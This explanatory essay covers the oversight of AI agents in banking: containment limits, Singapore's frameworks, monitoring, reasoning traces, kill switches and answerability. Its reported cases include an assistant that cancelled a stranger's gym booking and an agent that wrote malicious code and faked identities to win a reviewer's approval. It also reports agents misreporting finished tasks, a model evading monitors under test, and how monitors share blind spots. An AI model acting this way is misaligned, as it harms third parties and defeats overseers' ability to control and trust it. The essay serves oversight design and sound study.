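External containment limits an agent from outside, through sealed environments, account permissions, spending caps and monitors that call in a person. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes what can happen without it. A man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and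 could not undo the cancellation. The column describes how a brokerage could have an equivalent gap, for instance if the customer's screen showed an order limit that the firm's servers did not enforce.

External limits on payments can be very precise. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes approvals tied to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot alter a transaction after a person approves it. No single party should be able to request, approve and execute a payment.

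A spending cap has to cover the trajectory as well as the single action. If an agent can make at most n payments a day of at most m each, and the bank also caps the daily total at C, the most it can pay out in a day is

min(n × m, C).

With 60 payments of up to €10,000 each and no total cap, the agent could move €600,000. A total cap of €50,000 limits it to that amount, however it reasons and whatever its goal.

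Caps and permissions work only on things that software can measure. The bank can enforce most of its boundaries and triggers from outside, but whether the agent follows the purpose and the considerations depends mainly on its dispositions. The bank should therefore be far more confident about the boundaries and triggers than about the rest of its agenda. External limits also don't stop the agent from looking for another way to reach the blocked result, as the university agent did.

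### Two frameworks from Singapore

Singapore has gone further than most countries in turning these ideas into guidance for firms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it. The current version takes account of comments from more than 60 companies.

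The guide separates an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on how much it decides its own steps. A bank can reduce either one. It might give an agent read-only access and let it investigate freely, or let it change records only by a fixed procedure. IMDA also advises firms to consider how serious a mistake would be and how easily they could reverse it, and acknowledges that conventional software suits some tasks better. In a case study of a popular open-source agent, it recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its prompt.

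In another case study, Dayos, a company that sells business automation, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

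An outsider could check these limits, which is an advantage over a general promise of human oversight. However, the agent judges how urgent and complex each request is. "Access requests" belong to the lowest tier and "permission modifications" to the highest, and an employee's request for access to the payroll folder could plausibly fall into either. If the agent's judgment determines the tier, it also determines whether a person looks at the case. An action can also seem more reversible than it is. Dayos can withdraw access to a folder, but the person who had access may remember what was in it. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licensing costs but does not give an error rate.

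The second framework is specific to finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology companies in July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it covers what an agent is authorized to do, how a firm assesses a proposed action before the agent takes it, and what records the firm keeps in case the outcome differs from what people intended. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* explains that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice, so firms need real-time safeguards that hold agents to mandates and risk limits set in advance.

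SAFR thus places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its effect. There, according to Fintech News Singapore, firms can authorise the action, call in a human reviewer and record the decision. The framework is meant for agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, among other things. Firms are free to ignore it because, as Baker McKenzie points out, it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

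For the alert-closing agent, a checkpoint of this kind could reliably block a closure on a customer who is already under investigation. But a checkpoint that assesses each proposed action separately would approve closing the alerts on all twelve restaurants, just as it would approve each of the secretary's decisions to decline a meeting. To catch these patterns, it needs running totals by owner, by explanation or by type of person affected, and somebody has to decide in advance which totals to keep.

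Customers' own agents pose another problem because the bank did not write their terms. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that banks have little visibility into who these agents are or what mandates they hold. A bank cannot check a payment against a mandate that only the customer can read. MAS plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol to let these agents transact securely. In the meantime, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has urged people not to give agents their account details.

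### Four kinds of failure

When a goal-directed agent causes harm, the bank needs to know what to fix. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection.

A specification failure occurs when the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable for the job. The missing trigger for the relatives' restaurants would be one, at least if the bank could reasonably have thought of it.

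In a translation failure, the agenda is sound but the software does not convey it in a form the agent can use. Suppose a programmer replaces the consideration about the size of an increase with a rule that accepts any increase below 200%, because that is easier to code. The rule leaves out the reason for the consideration, so a careful launderer can satisfy it by keeping the increase to 190%.

A compliance failure occurs when an agent receives its agenda correctly but departs from it. According to SC Media, Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Tests are designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use, but this case shows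 that an agent may try to manipulate the person approving its work instead of accepting the limit.

Inspection fails when nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda, or when nobody is able to. Baum and colleagues would count a million correct explanations as this kind of failure if no human could read them. They also cite a study in which live agents reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. An inspector who relied on the agents' accounts would have missed this, so the bank should take its records from the case system wherever it can.

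The bank can use these categories to find the fault. It first adds the missing consideration to the agenda and reruns the old alerts. If the agent now refers the bad ones, the specification was at fault. If nothing changes, the bank checks the text that reached the model. If the consideration is missing from that text or reduced to a crude percentage, the fault probably lies in translation. If it is intact, the fault probably lies in compliance. Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for careless specification or inspection, and the provider for failures of translation and compliance. That division is rather too simple for a bank that writes much of its agent's harness itself.

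### Whether an agenda can keep up

No agenda can anticipate everything, and some critics think this defeats the approach of setting limits in advance. *Delegation Without Living Governance* cites a principle from Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, and interprets it to mean that a regulator must be at least as complex and fast as the system it regulates. A written rule is neither, so the paper calls for governance that adapts continuously while the system runs.

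Baum and colleagues agree that a complete agenda is impossible but argue that it is unnecessary, because the professor needs to give only the reasons she can state now, in a form she can revise when inspection reveals others. Triggers for unfamiliar situations cover part of what she has not foreseen.

This is a good answer when errors are reversible and somebody discovers them quickly. Suppose a new laundering method leads the agent to close three alerts a day wrongly. The bank inspects every T days and needs a further L days to revise the agenda and install the new version. If the method appears at a random moment between inspections, and the next inspection always detects it, the expected number of wrong closures before the repair is

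3 × (T/2 + L).

That is 75 with monthly inspections and ten days for the repair, but between 16 and 17 with weekly inspections and two days. The speed of revision therefore matters as much as the quality of the first draft. Banks may not be ready to revise mandates that quickly. The executive who wrote in The Business Times about measuring oversight asked a senior banker at a global bank if it could update an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances change. The banker found the question difficult and thought it needed more analysis.

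An agent must interpret even a complete agenda, and the Financial Stability Board has warned that agents may interpret defined goals in unexpected ways. Baum and colleagues address this only indirectly, through three requirements for the technology. The agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes, people must be able to understand its actions in terms of the agenda, and revisions must take effect promptly. An agent that interprets "find laundering" as "clear the queue" fails the first requirement, and external triggers may limit the damage until somebody notices.

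That answer identifies the fault but does little to prevent it. The considerations are most exposed to it, since they exist for cases that fixed rules don't cover. Baum and colleagues themselves cite research in which language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were mixed with irrelevant ones, as they are in a customer's file.

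They think firms should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight needs an agenda and current technology cannot make the agent follow one. They also think the evidence on existing agents suggests that current technology cannot do this. Taken literally, their position would halt many projects. Postponement seems right where external limits cannot contain the worst mistakes, as with the alert-closing agent, whose errors have no measurable size. It is too strict for an agent with a €50,000 daily cap and payments that the bank can recall, because an agenda that this agent follows imperfectly may be good enough.

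### Control on paper

An agenda produces documents, inspection records and a revision history, which look like control even when nobody is exercising it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk and do not claim to eliminate it, but they argue that their approach makes pretence easier to recognise. An agenda must give reasons for its rules, and inspection requires somebody to read whole trajectories, not just store logs. The principal also remains answerable even if she completed every form.

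Someone still has to inspect the agent's work to recognize a problem. The alert-closing agent closes about 4,500 alerts in a five-day week, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 225 hours. Any practical inspection will therefore rely on summaries, and a firm can easily choose summaries that show no problems. Baum and colleagues insist that institutions treat the inspector's time as non-negotiable, but they offer no way to make an unwilling firm provide it.

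A supervisor could ask when the bank last changed the agenda, which of the agent's actions led to the change, and how many closures the agent made differently afterwards. If the agenda has stayed the same for a year while launderers changed their methods, it probably has little practical effect. The bank could also plant a false pattern across several files, each plausible on its own, and see whether its inspectors find it.

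### Whether this counts as oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that writing an agent's agenda before it acts and reading its logs afterwards can contribute to this oversight. They describe the agent's use as repeated rounds of specification, action and inspection, so revising the agenda between rounds is part of overseeing a running system. Reading the logs helps with the duty to monitor for unexpected performance, and an agenda written as reasons helps people interpret what the agent did. To let people override and stop the system, they rely on quick revisions together with external limits that bring a person back into the process.

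They claim only that their approach is compatible with Article 14. The bank would probably write its agenda under Article 26, which covers organisations that use AI. Nobody yet knows whether writing the agenda could count as a substantial modification and so give the bank the developer's duties as well.

The argument works well for understanding and monitoring but less well for overriding. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Revising the agenda improves future loan decisions but doesn't reverse a refusal the agent has already made. Baum and colleagues accept that anticipatory oversight needs to be combined with reactive oversight, so by their account a bank that offered only an agenda would not provide enough oversight.

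The GDPR probably creates a similar difficulty, because an applicant who challenges an automated refusal under Article 22 may be entitled to have a person consider her case. The person who wrote the agenda may have thought carefully about applicants in general but has never seen her file.

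## Monitoring an agent and stopping it

Limits set in advance are not enough. People must also be able to monitor an agent while it runs and to halt it or undo its actions, since monitoring and intervention are each of little use without the other.

### Logs, explanations and written reasoning

An action log records what the agent did, such as the files it opened, the searches it ran and the changes it made. The bank's own systems should write the log, so that the agent cannot edit it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier, since a bank with fifty agents otherwise can't tell which one acted. It also suggests watching for agents that open more customer records than their task requires, since they may be exceeding that task.

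A long log can be evidence of an agent's aim, even though it doesn't record motives. Suppose the agent stops searching as soon as it finds an innocent explanation, but keeps going when the first thing it finds is suspicious. If it does this over several hundred alerts, it might be looking for reasons to close them. An honest investigator would also spend longer on suspicious cases, so the bank should compare the agent's searches with those of its best investigators on the same alerts.

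The agent writes an explanation for somebody else, usually after it has decided. A person can check the claims in the closing note on the restaurant, such as the date of the festival. But even if every claim is true, the festival may not be why the agent closed the alert.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works, before it acts. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, so this text often contains some of the reasoning they rely on. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the written reasoning showed that the agent had noted a rule before breaking it, while a log could show only that the rule had appeared on the agent's screen.

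A model can do part of its work without writing it down, and some of what it writes may have no effect on its actions. A bad aim stated in the written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the agent writes that it should close the remaining alerts because the queue must be empty by five, the bank has a good reason to intervene. Without such a statement, the agent may have a sound aim or may not have mentioned a bad one.

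| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent did, and in what order | Why it did so | Compare patterns with those of good investigators |
| Explanation | Reasons that somebody can verify | Whether those reasons affected the decision | Change the cited fact and rerun the case |
| Written reasoning | Plans and aims the model wrote down | Anything it did not write down | Give the agent a known reason to misbehave and see whether the text reveals it |

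### How much written reasoning reveals in 2026

Researchers already doubted that written reasoning would stay informative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* describes a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. It is fragile partly because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

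In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved, and acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial".

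OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier model.

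The fall in flags is encouraging only if the monitoring detected about the same share of misbehaviour in both models. If Astra misbehaved as often but the monitoring caught half as much of it, the number of flags would also halve. OpenAI's separate tests of whether the model respects boundaries make this explanation less likely, but a developer that relies on flags to measure progress has to rule it out.

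For monitoring, the design of future models may matter more than Astra's. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of a model repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until no one could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

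A bank has little influence over any of this. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. If the new model's written reasoning reveals less, a monitor that depends on that reasoning will find fewer problems, and the bank's dashboard will seem to show that the agent has improved. The bank should therefore retest both its monitoring and its agent whenever the model changes.

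### Harms that appear only over many steps

Even a complete record of each step can miss a harm that exists only in the total. The bank's agent normally closes 900 of its 1,000 daily alerts. If each alert independently has a 90% chance of closure, the daily total has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5.

The trigger that stops the agent at 930 closures is therefore set a little over three standard deviations above normal, so it will rarely go off by accident.

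Now suppose a revised prompt makes the agent slightly more lenient, so that it closes 910 a day. Each of the ten extra closures has a decent written reason, and 910 is an unremarkable total for one day. The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with the square root. The running total will therefore take

(30 / 10)² = 9 days

to stand out as clearly as 930 closures do in a single day. By then the agent has closed 90 alerts that it would previously have referred. Real alerts vary more than this calculation assumes, and the bank would not know on which day to start counting, so it would probably need longer.

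Watching the whole trajectory can reveal small changes, but it takes time. If the bank lowers the trigger to 915 to catch them sooner, normal variation will set it off about once every three weeks, and the manager may learn to ignore it.

### AI systems that watch agents

AI-assisted oversight often relies on an AI monitor, a second model that reads an agent's actions, and often its reasoning, and estimates how suspicious they are. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software alerts a person or blocks the action. According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so in some cases people may need another AI agent to detect the errors.

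IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued non-binding guidance for supervisors on 25 May 2026 that covers agents as well as older forms of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some of IOSCO's member authorities are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses the performance of another.

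Developers already monitor agents on a large scale. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

People may still govern an agent even if they see only what a machine flags. Banks have long used a similar arrangement to check for money laundering. Investigators never saw most transactions, because monitoring software selected which ones raised an alert. Few people would say that human governance of these checks ended when banks installed the software.

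People know less about how an AI monitor selects cases than about how a written rule does. Someone can read a rule that flags cash deposits which triple in a week, ask why the bank chose it, and argue for a different one, whereas an AI monitor may apply a standard that nobody wrote. The threshold for flagging may also depend more on the size of the bank's team than on risk. If the staff can examine 50 flags a day, the manager will be tempted to adjust the monitor until it produces 50.

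Governance can still be human under these conditions if people decide what the monitor looks for, check some of the agent's actions that it did not flag, and can change it when they disagree with its results. If they review only the actions it flags, the monitor determines which ones anyone will question.

### Who checks the monitor

The monitor can fail too, so something has to check it. If a third model does that, it also needs checking, and so on. In practice, adding more models to the chain soon stops being useful.

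Suppose a monitor misses 20% of wrongful closures. If other monitors have the same miss rate and fail independently, two together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But suppose any similar model would also miss half of the closures that the first monitor misses, or 10% of all wrongful closures, perhaps because all of them accept a festival story. Two monitors then miss about 11% and three miss about 10%, and the bank cannot get below 10% by adding more similar monitors.

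An agent and its monitor are likely to share blind spots when they come from the same supplier or learned from similar data. The Financial Stability Board warns of a related problem across whole markets, where many firms that rely on the same models may make the same mistakes together. It also warns that agents may collude with other agents. Even without collusion, a second agent may help little, as the losses from the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine showed.

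A bank can reduce the overlap between the agent and its monitor by using a different supplier's model for the monitor and giving it different information. A monitor that reads the agent's closing note may accept the same explanation the agent did, while one that sees only the account history and ownership records at least has to reach its own conclusion.

People can test a monitor without redoing its work, which is the best reply to the regress. They can plant wrongful closures, as they might for human reviewers, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the bank can estimate that it catches 90% of errors of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. OpenAI learned about Astra's ability to evade monitors from a similar test, in which its testers knew when the model was trying to hide something.

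Planted cases cover only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. To find others, people have to read a random sample of closures that the monitor did not flag. Reading 300 of these at three minutes each takes an investigator 15 hours. If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged closures are wrong, but the agent's error rate was 1% before the bank had a monitor. Finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works well, though a single wrong closure might reveal a kind of error that the monitor misses and no planted case covers.

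These tests end the regress roughly as an audit does. An auditor checks only some of the invoices, and the chain of auditors checking other auditors stops at some point. The tests depend on the tester being able to recognise a wrongful closure, and on the bank choosing someone with nothing to lose by finding one.

Outside supervision is harder to arrange. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to monitor agents and intervene. An inspector who visits once a year can still ask for the results of planted tests, and could bring a few test cases that the bank and its suppliers have never seen.

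### Pausing, overriding, revoking and reversing

People use "stopping" an agent to refer to different actions. Pausing prevents the agent from starting new steps, but does not undo earlier ones and may leave a task half finished. Overriding replaces one of the agent's decisions with a person's, as when an investigator reopens the restaurant's alert while the agent continues working on other alerts.

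The bank can revoke the agent's access by removing its credentials, so that the case system rejects its next instruction. This works even if the agent ignores a command to stop, but only if the bank also revokes any other credentials the agent holds and cuts off any sub-agents it has started. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends systems that can change an agent's permissions in real time.

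Reversing an agent's action means undoing its effects, for example by recalling a payment. Pausing the agent or revoking its access does not help a person it has already harmed. The Board warns in its draft that it may be difficult or impossible to override or correct an agent's unauthorised actions.

The Board's idea of a kill switch includes gradual designs in which work passes from the system to people. For instance, the bank could remove the alert-closing agent's permission to close alerts but let it keep collecting records and drafting notes. That would still be disruptive, because the bank only has enough investigators to handle the 100 alerts a day that the agent refers, out of 1,000. A manager who knows this may wait for more evidence before intervening, and the agent will keep closing alerts in the meantime.

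### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-known failure to stop an automated system in finance involved conventional software, not AI. It happened at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In its 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what went wrong.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest of the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

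At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error on the order router. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders sent to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in over four million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

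Senior staff noticed the unusual positions when the market opened, so most of the delay came after detection. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, ran late when volumes were high, and did not show the applicable limits. The account holding the growing positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so no one could have enforced the limit by watching a screen.

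Knight also had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the SEC found that it had needed clear guidance on this. The technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

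Most of the orders would probably have looked normal to someone viewing them one at a time. The error was obvious only from comparing them with the customers' orders, and the SEC criticised Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

An agent's mistakes would vary more than Knight's, which came from one function repeating itself, and an agent might look for a way around a control that blocked it. Knight's case was harder than the bank's in one respect, because its staff had only seconds to act, although they could see the problem within minutes. The bank's alert-closing agent works through 1,000 cases a day, so the manager has days to intervene, but she may not notice that anything is wrong.

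### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

One way trading rules deal with speed is by requiring brokers to have controls designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. In the United States, the SEC adopted such a requirement in its 2010 market access rule, which it later found Knight Capital had violated. The controls should catch orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

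European rules on algorithmic trading require similar checks and a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

A limit that software applies before each trade caps the loss even if nobody notices a problem. A kill switch helps only after a person or a program has decided to use it, and it cancels only orders that have not yet become trades. If Knight Capital had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then.

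Both controls suit trading because an order is a bounded transaction with a price, a size and a status. The firm can add up its exposure at any moment, and it can withdraw a waiting order without leaving anything half done. If it holds shares it doesn't want, it can usually sell them, though perhaps at a loss.

An open-ended task has few of these features. No single number measures how far a month of alert closures has gone wrong, so the bank has no threshold to enforce that is as clear as a capital limit. Some effects also occur outside the bank's systems. The bank can easily reopen an alert, but the money may already have left the country.

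A bank can make some of an agent's work more like trading. If the agent's alert closures took effect only at the end of the next day, the manager could cancel them all at once until then, like unexecuted orders. The delay is acceptable for closing alerts but may not be for blocking a stolen card.

### How much harm occurs before the halt

Stopping is an adequate safeguard only if people can tolerate or reverse the harm that builds up before it takes effect. Let r be the number of harmful actions a day. The time until the agent stops is

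T = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt.

If people can reverse each harmful action within w days, then by the time the agent stops, the number that has become permanent is

r × (T − w),

or zero if T is less than w. Before deploying the agent, the bank should be able to say what number it could accept.

At Knight, w was close to zero because the firm could sell the shares but could not undo the trades. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

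For the alert-closing agent, take the revised prompt that leads to ten extra closures a day, and suppose that all ten alerts deserved an investigation. Detection takes nine days, the manager needs one more to decide, and revoking access takes a minute. Suppose also that launderers move their money two days after an alert closes. The number of alerts that the bank can no longer reopen in time is then about

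10 × (10 − 2) = 80.

| What the bank improves | T in days | Closures it can no longer correct in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 80 |
| A halt in one second instead of a minute | 10 | 80 |
| A decision within the hour | about 9 | about 70 |
| Detection within one day | 2 | 0 |

An AI monitor that detected the change on the first day could prevent almost all the permanent harm here, if people had tested it on this kind of error. A faster stop button would not help. At Knight, by contrast, a rule for disconnecting the router would have helped far more than a better view of the positions.

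Even the last row is optimistic, because the bank would still have to find the 20 bad closures among about 1,820 from those two days. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 91 hours, and the money may move before the investigators reach the right file. Time spent searching effectively shortens w. The bank can lengthen w, for example by holding large transfers abroad for a few days after an alert closes, but this would also delay innocent customers.

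The calculation covers only a change that somebody eventually notices. The agent also closes nine alerts wrongly on an ordinary day, or about 2,250 over 250 working days, and a stop button can't help with most of these errors because nobody ever detects them. The bank can reduce the number of errors by improving the agent or checking more of its work, but it has to decide in advance whether it can tolerate the rest, and its supervisor may disagree.

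## Who answers for what an agent does

When an inspector finds that the bank's AI agent wrongly closed an alert, someone at the bank has to account for a decision that no person made, approved or saw.

### Cause, liability, blame and answerability

People use "responsible" in several senses, and many disputes about AI come from switching between them. Suppose the restaurant with the festival story was laundering money after all.

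The agent caused the alert to close. The bank that deployed it and the company that trained its model also caused this, though less directly. Causing harm does not imply fault, just as a driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but is not at fault.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. The law can impose it on a bank even if all its staff behaved well, and someone other than the liable party can sometimes pay, as an insurer does after a car accident.

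A person is blameworthy if she did something wrong without a good excuse, so that others could fairly resent her for it. For example, a manager is blameworthy if she knew that the agent accepted festival stories too readily and left it running.

Answerability is a standing duty to explain and justify an outcome to the people it affects, regardless of fault. For example, the head of compliance may have to give the inspector a full account of the restaurant's alert even if they did nothing wrong.

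### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. With an ordinary machine, the maker who built it with a fault or the operator who misused it usually meets this condition. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

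His argument is strongest for single actions. Nobody at the bank could have foreseen that the agent would accept this story about this festival, although anyone could have foreseen that it would accept some false stories. The bank therefore had warning, and it chose to tolerate a certain number of these errors. The gap in blame is still real, because it is hard to blame a particular person for one error within a rate that everyone had accepted.

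In practice, people often blame someone anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open and the control room light showed only that the plant had sent it the signal to close. Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often.

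The clerk who signs 400 closures a day is an obvious candidate for blame because his signature is on the file. Blaming him is easier than asking who decided that 72 seconds per closure was enough. Both the responsibility gap, where too little blame is assigned, and the crumple zone, where one person takes too much, arise when the person who acts or signs has little power over the system.

### Strict moral answerability

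Baum and colleagues try to avoid both problems by separating the duty to answer from blame. They adopt "strict moral answerability", which one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. Under it, a person who delegates work to an agent must account for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything right.

The argument starts with roles. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring patients. These obligations exist before anything goes wrong, and the legal philosopher R. A. Duff holds that they also determine what a person must answer for afterwards. When the secretary agent cuts a student off from supervision, the professor therefore has to show that the terms she set for the agent, and her later checks, were adequate for someone with her duties to students, even if she never saw the message.

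The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener accepts the requirement but thinks people can meet it earlier. The professor had no chance to catch the particular message, but she had a chance to take precautions against that type of harm, which is itself a way of responding to the reasons against it. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

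The professor can answer in several ways. She can justify what happened, for instance by showing that the declined meetings mattered less than the work that replaced them. She can offer an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or show that the harm fell outside her role. If none of these answers is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse the failure.

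According to Baum and colleagues, the people whose interests the role protects have the power to demand this answer, even when nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning. A bank therefore cannot refuse to answer by saying that its model is hard to explain. In money laundering, victims of the original crime have the best claim to an answer, but they will never hear about the closure, so a financial supervisor has to ask on their behalf.

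Strict answerability has a drawback that the theory may understate. An inquiry takes months and can damage a career even if it clears the person, and newspapers rarely distinguish between answering for a failure and being to blame for it. Even so, strict answerability holds different people to account than a crumple zone does. The clerk has to answer only for how he did his reviews, because he did not choose the agent, its limits or the time for each file. The people who chose those things have to answer for the rest.

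### A hidden disposition and a changed model

Suppose the developer's training left the agent too trusting of any explanation that mentions a real local event. The bank tested the agent on thousands of old alerts, but few involved such an explanation, so the tests didn't reveal the fault and the bank couldn't have known about it.

Baum and colleagues would hold both the bank and the developer fully answerable. They reject the idea that more responsibility for one party leaves less for the others. The bank must explain why it relied on those tests and what it did to limit undetected mistakes, and the developer must explain the training. If the bank's precautions were good, it has an excuse and deserves no blame.

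The inspector has authority over the bank, but only the developer can explain the disposition. A bank can prepare for this by insisting on a contract that gives it the developer's test results and help with investigations. If it signed without those terms, it must also answer for failing to take that precaution.

Now suppose the supplier replaces the model overnight and tells nobody. The bank might say that the agent it tested is not the one that closed the alert. However, a bank can prepare for silent changes without knowing what they will be. For example, every night it could rerun 200 old alerts that the agent should refer and has always referred. If the new model wrongly closes 1% of such alerts, the chance that the first night's test reveals at least one is

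1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A bank that never ran this test has a poor excuse for missing a supplier's change, because the test costs little to run and the Financial Stability Board has warned firms about such changes. If the bank ran the test and it did not catch the change, the bank has a much better excuse and the supplier has more to explain.

A small bank may have to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without the agent. Its main precaution would then have been not to use the agent for this work. It seems reasonable to require a licensed bank to explain why it deployed an agent it could not inspect, even if the choice turns out to have been sensible. Critics could object that refusing is always possible, so this reasoning makes everyone answerable for everything. That would be a serious objection if being answerable meant being blamed, but here it means having to explain the decision.

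None of this settles who pays. Baum and colleagues leave liability open, and the bank and its supplier can partly settle it by contract.

### The Senior Managers regime

British financial regulation already combines a strict duty to answer with penalties that depend on fault. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve the people who hold senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. In a bank, these responsibilities include the controls against financial crime.

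When a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise her if it proves that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have required managers to prove they had acted properly.

The standard already covers failures that start with a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised its main supplier.

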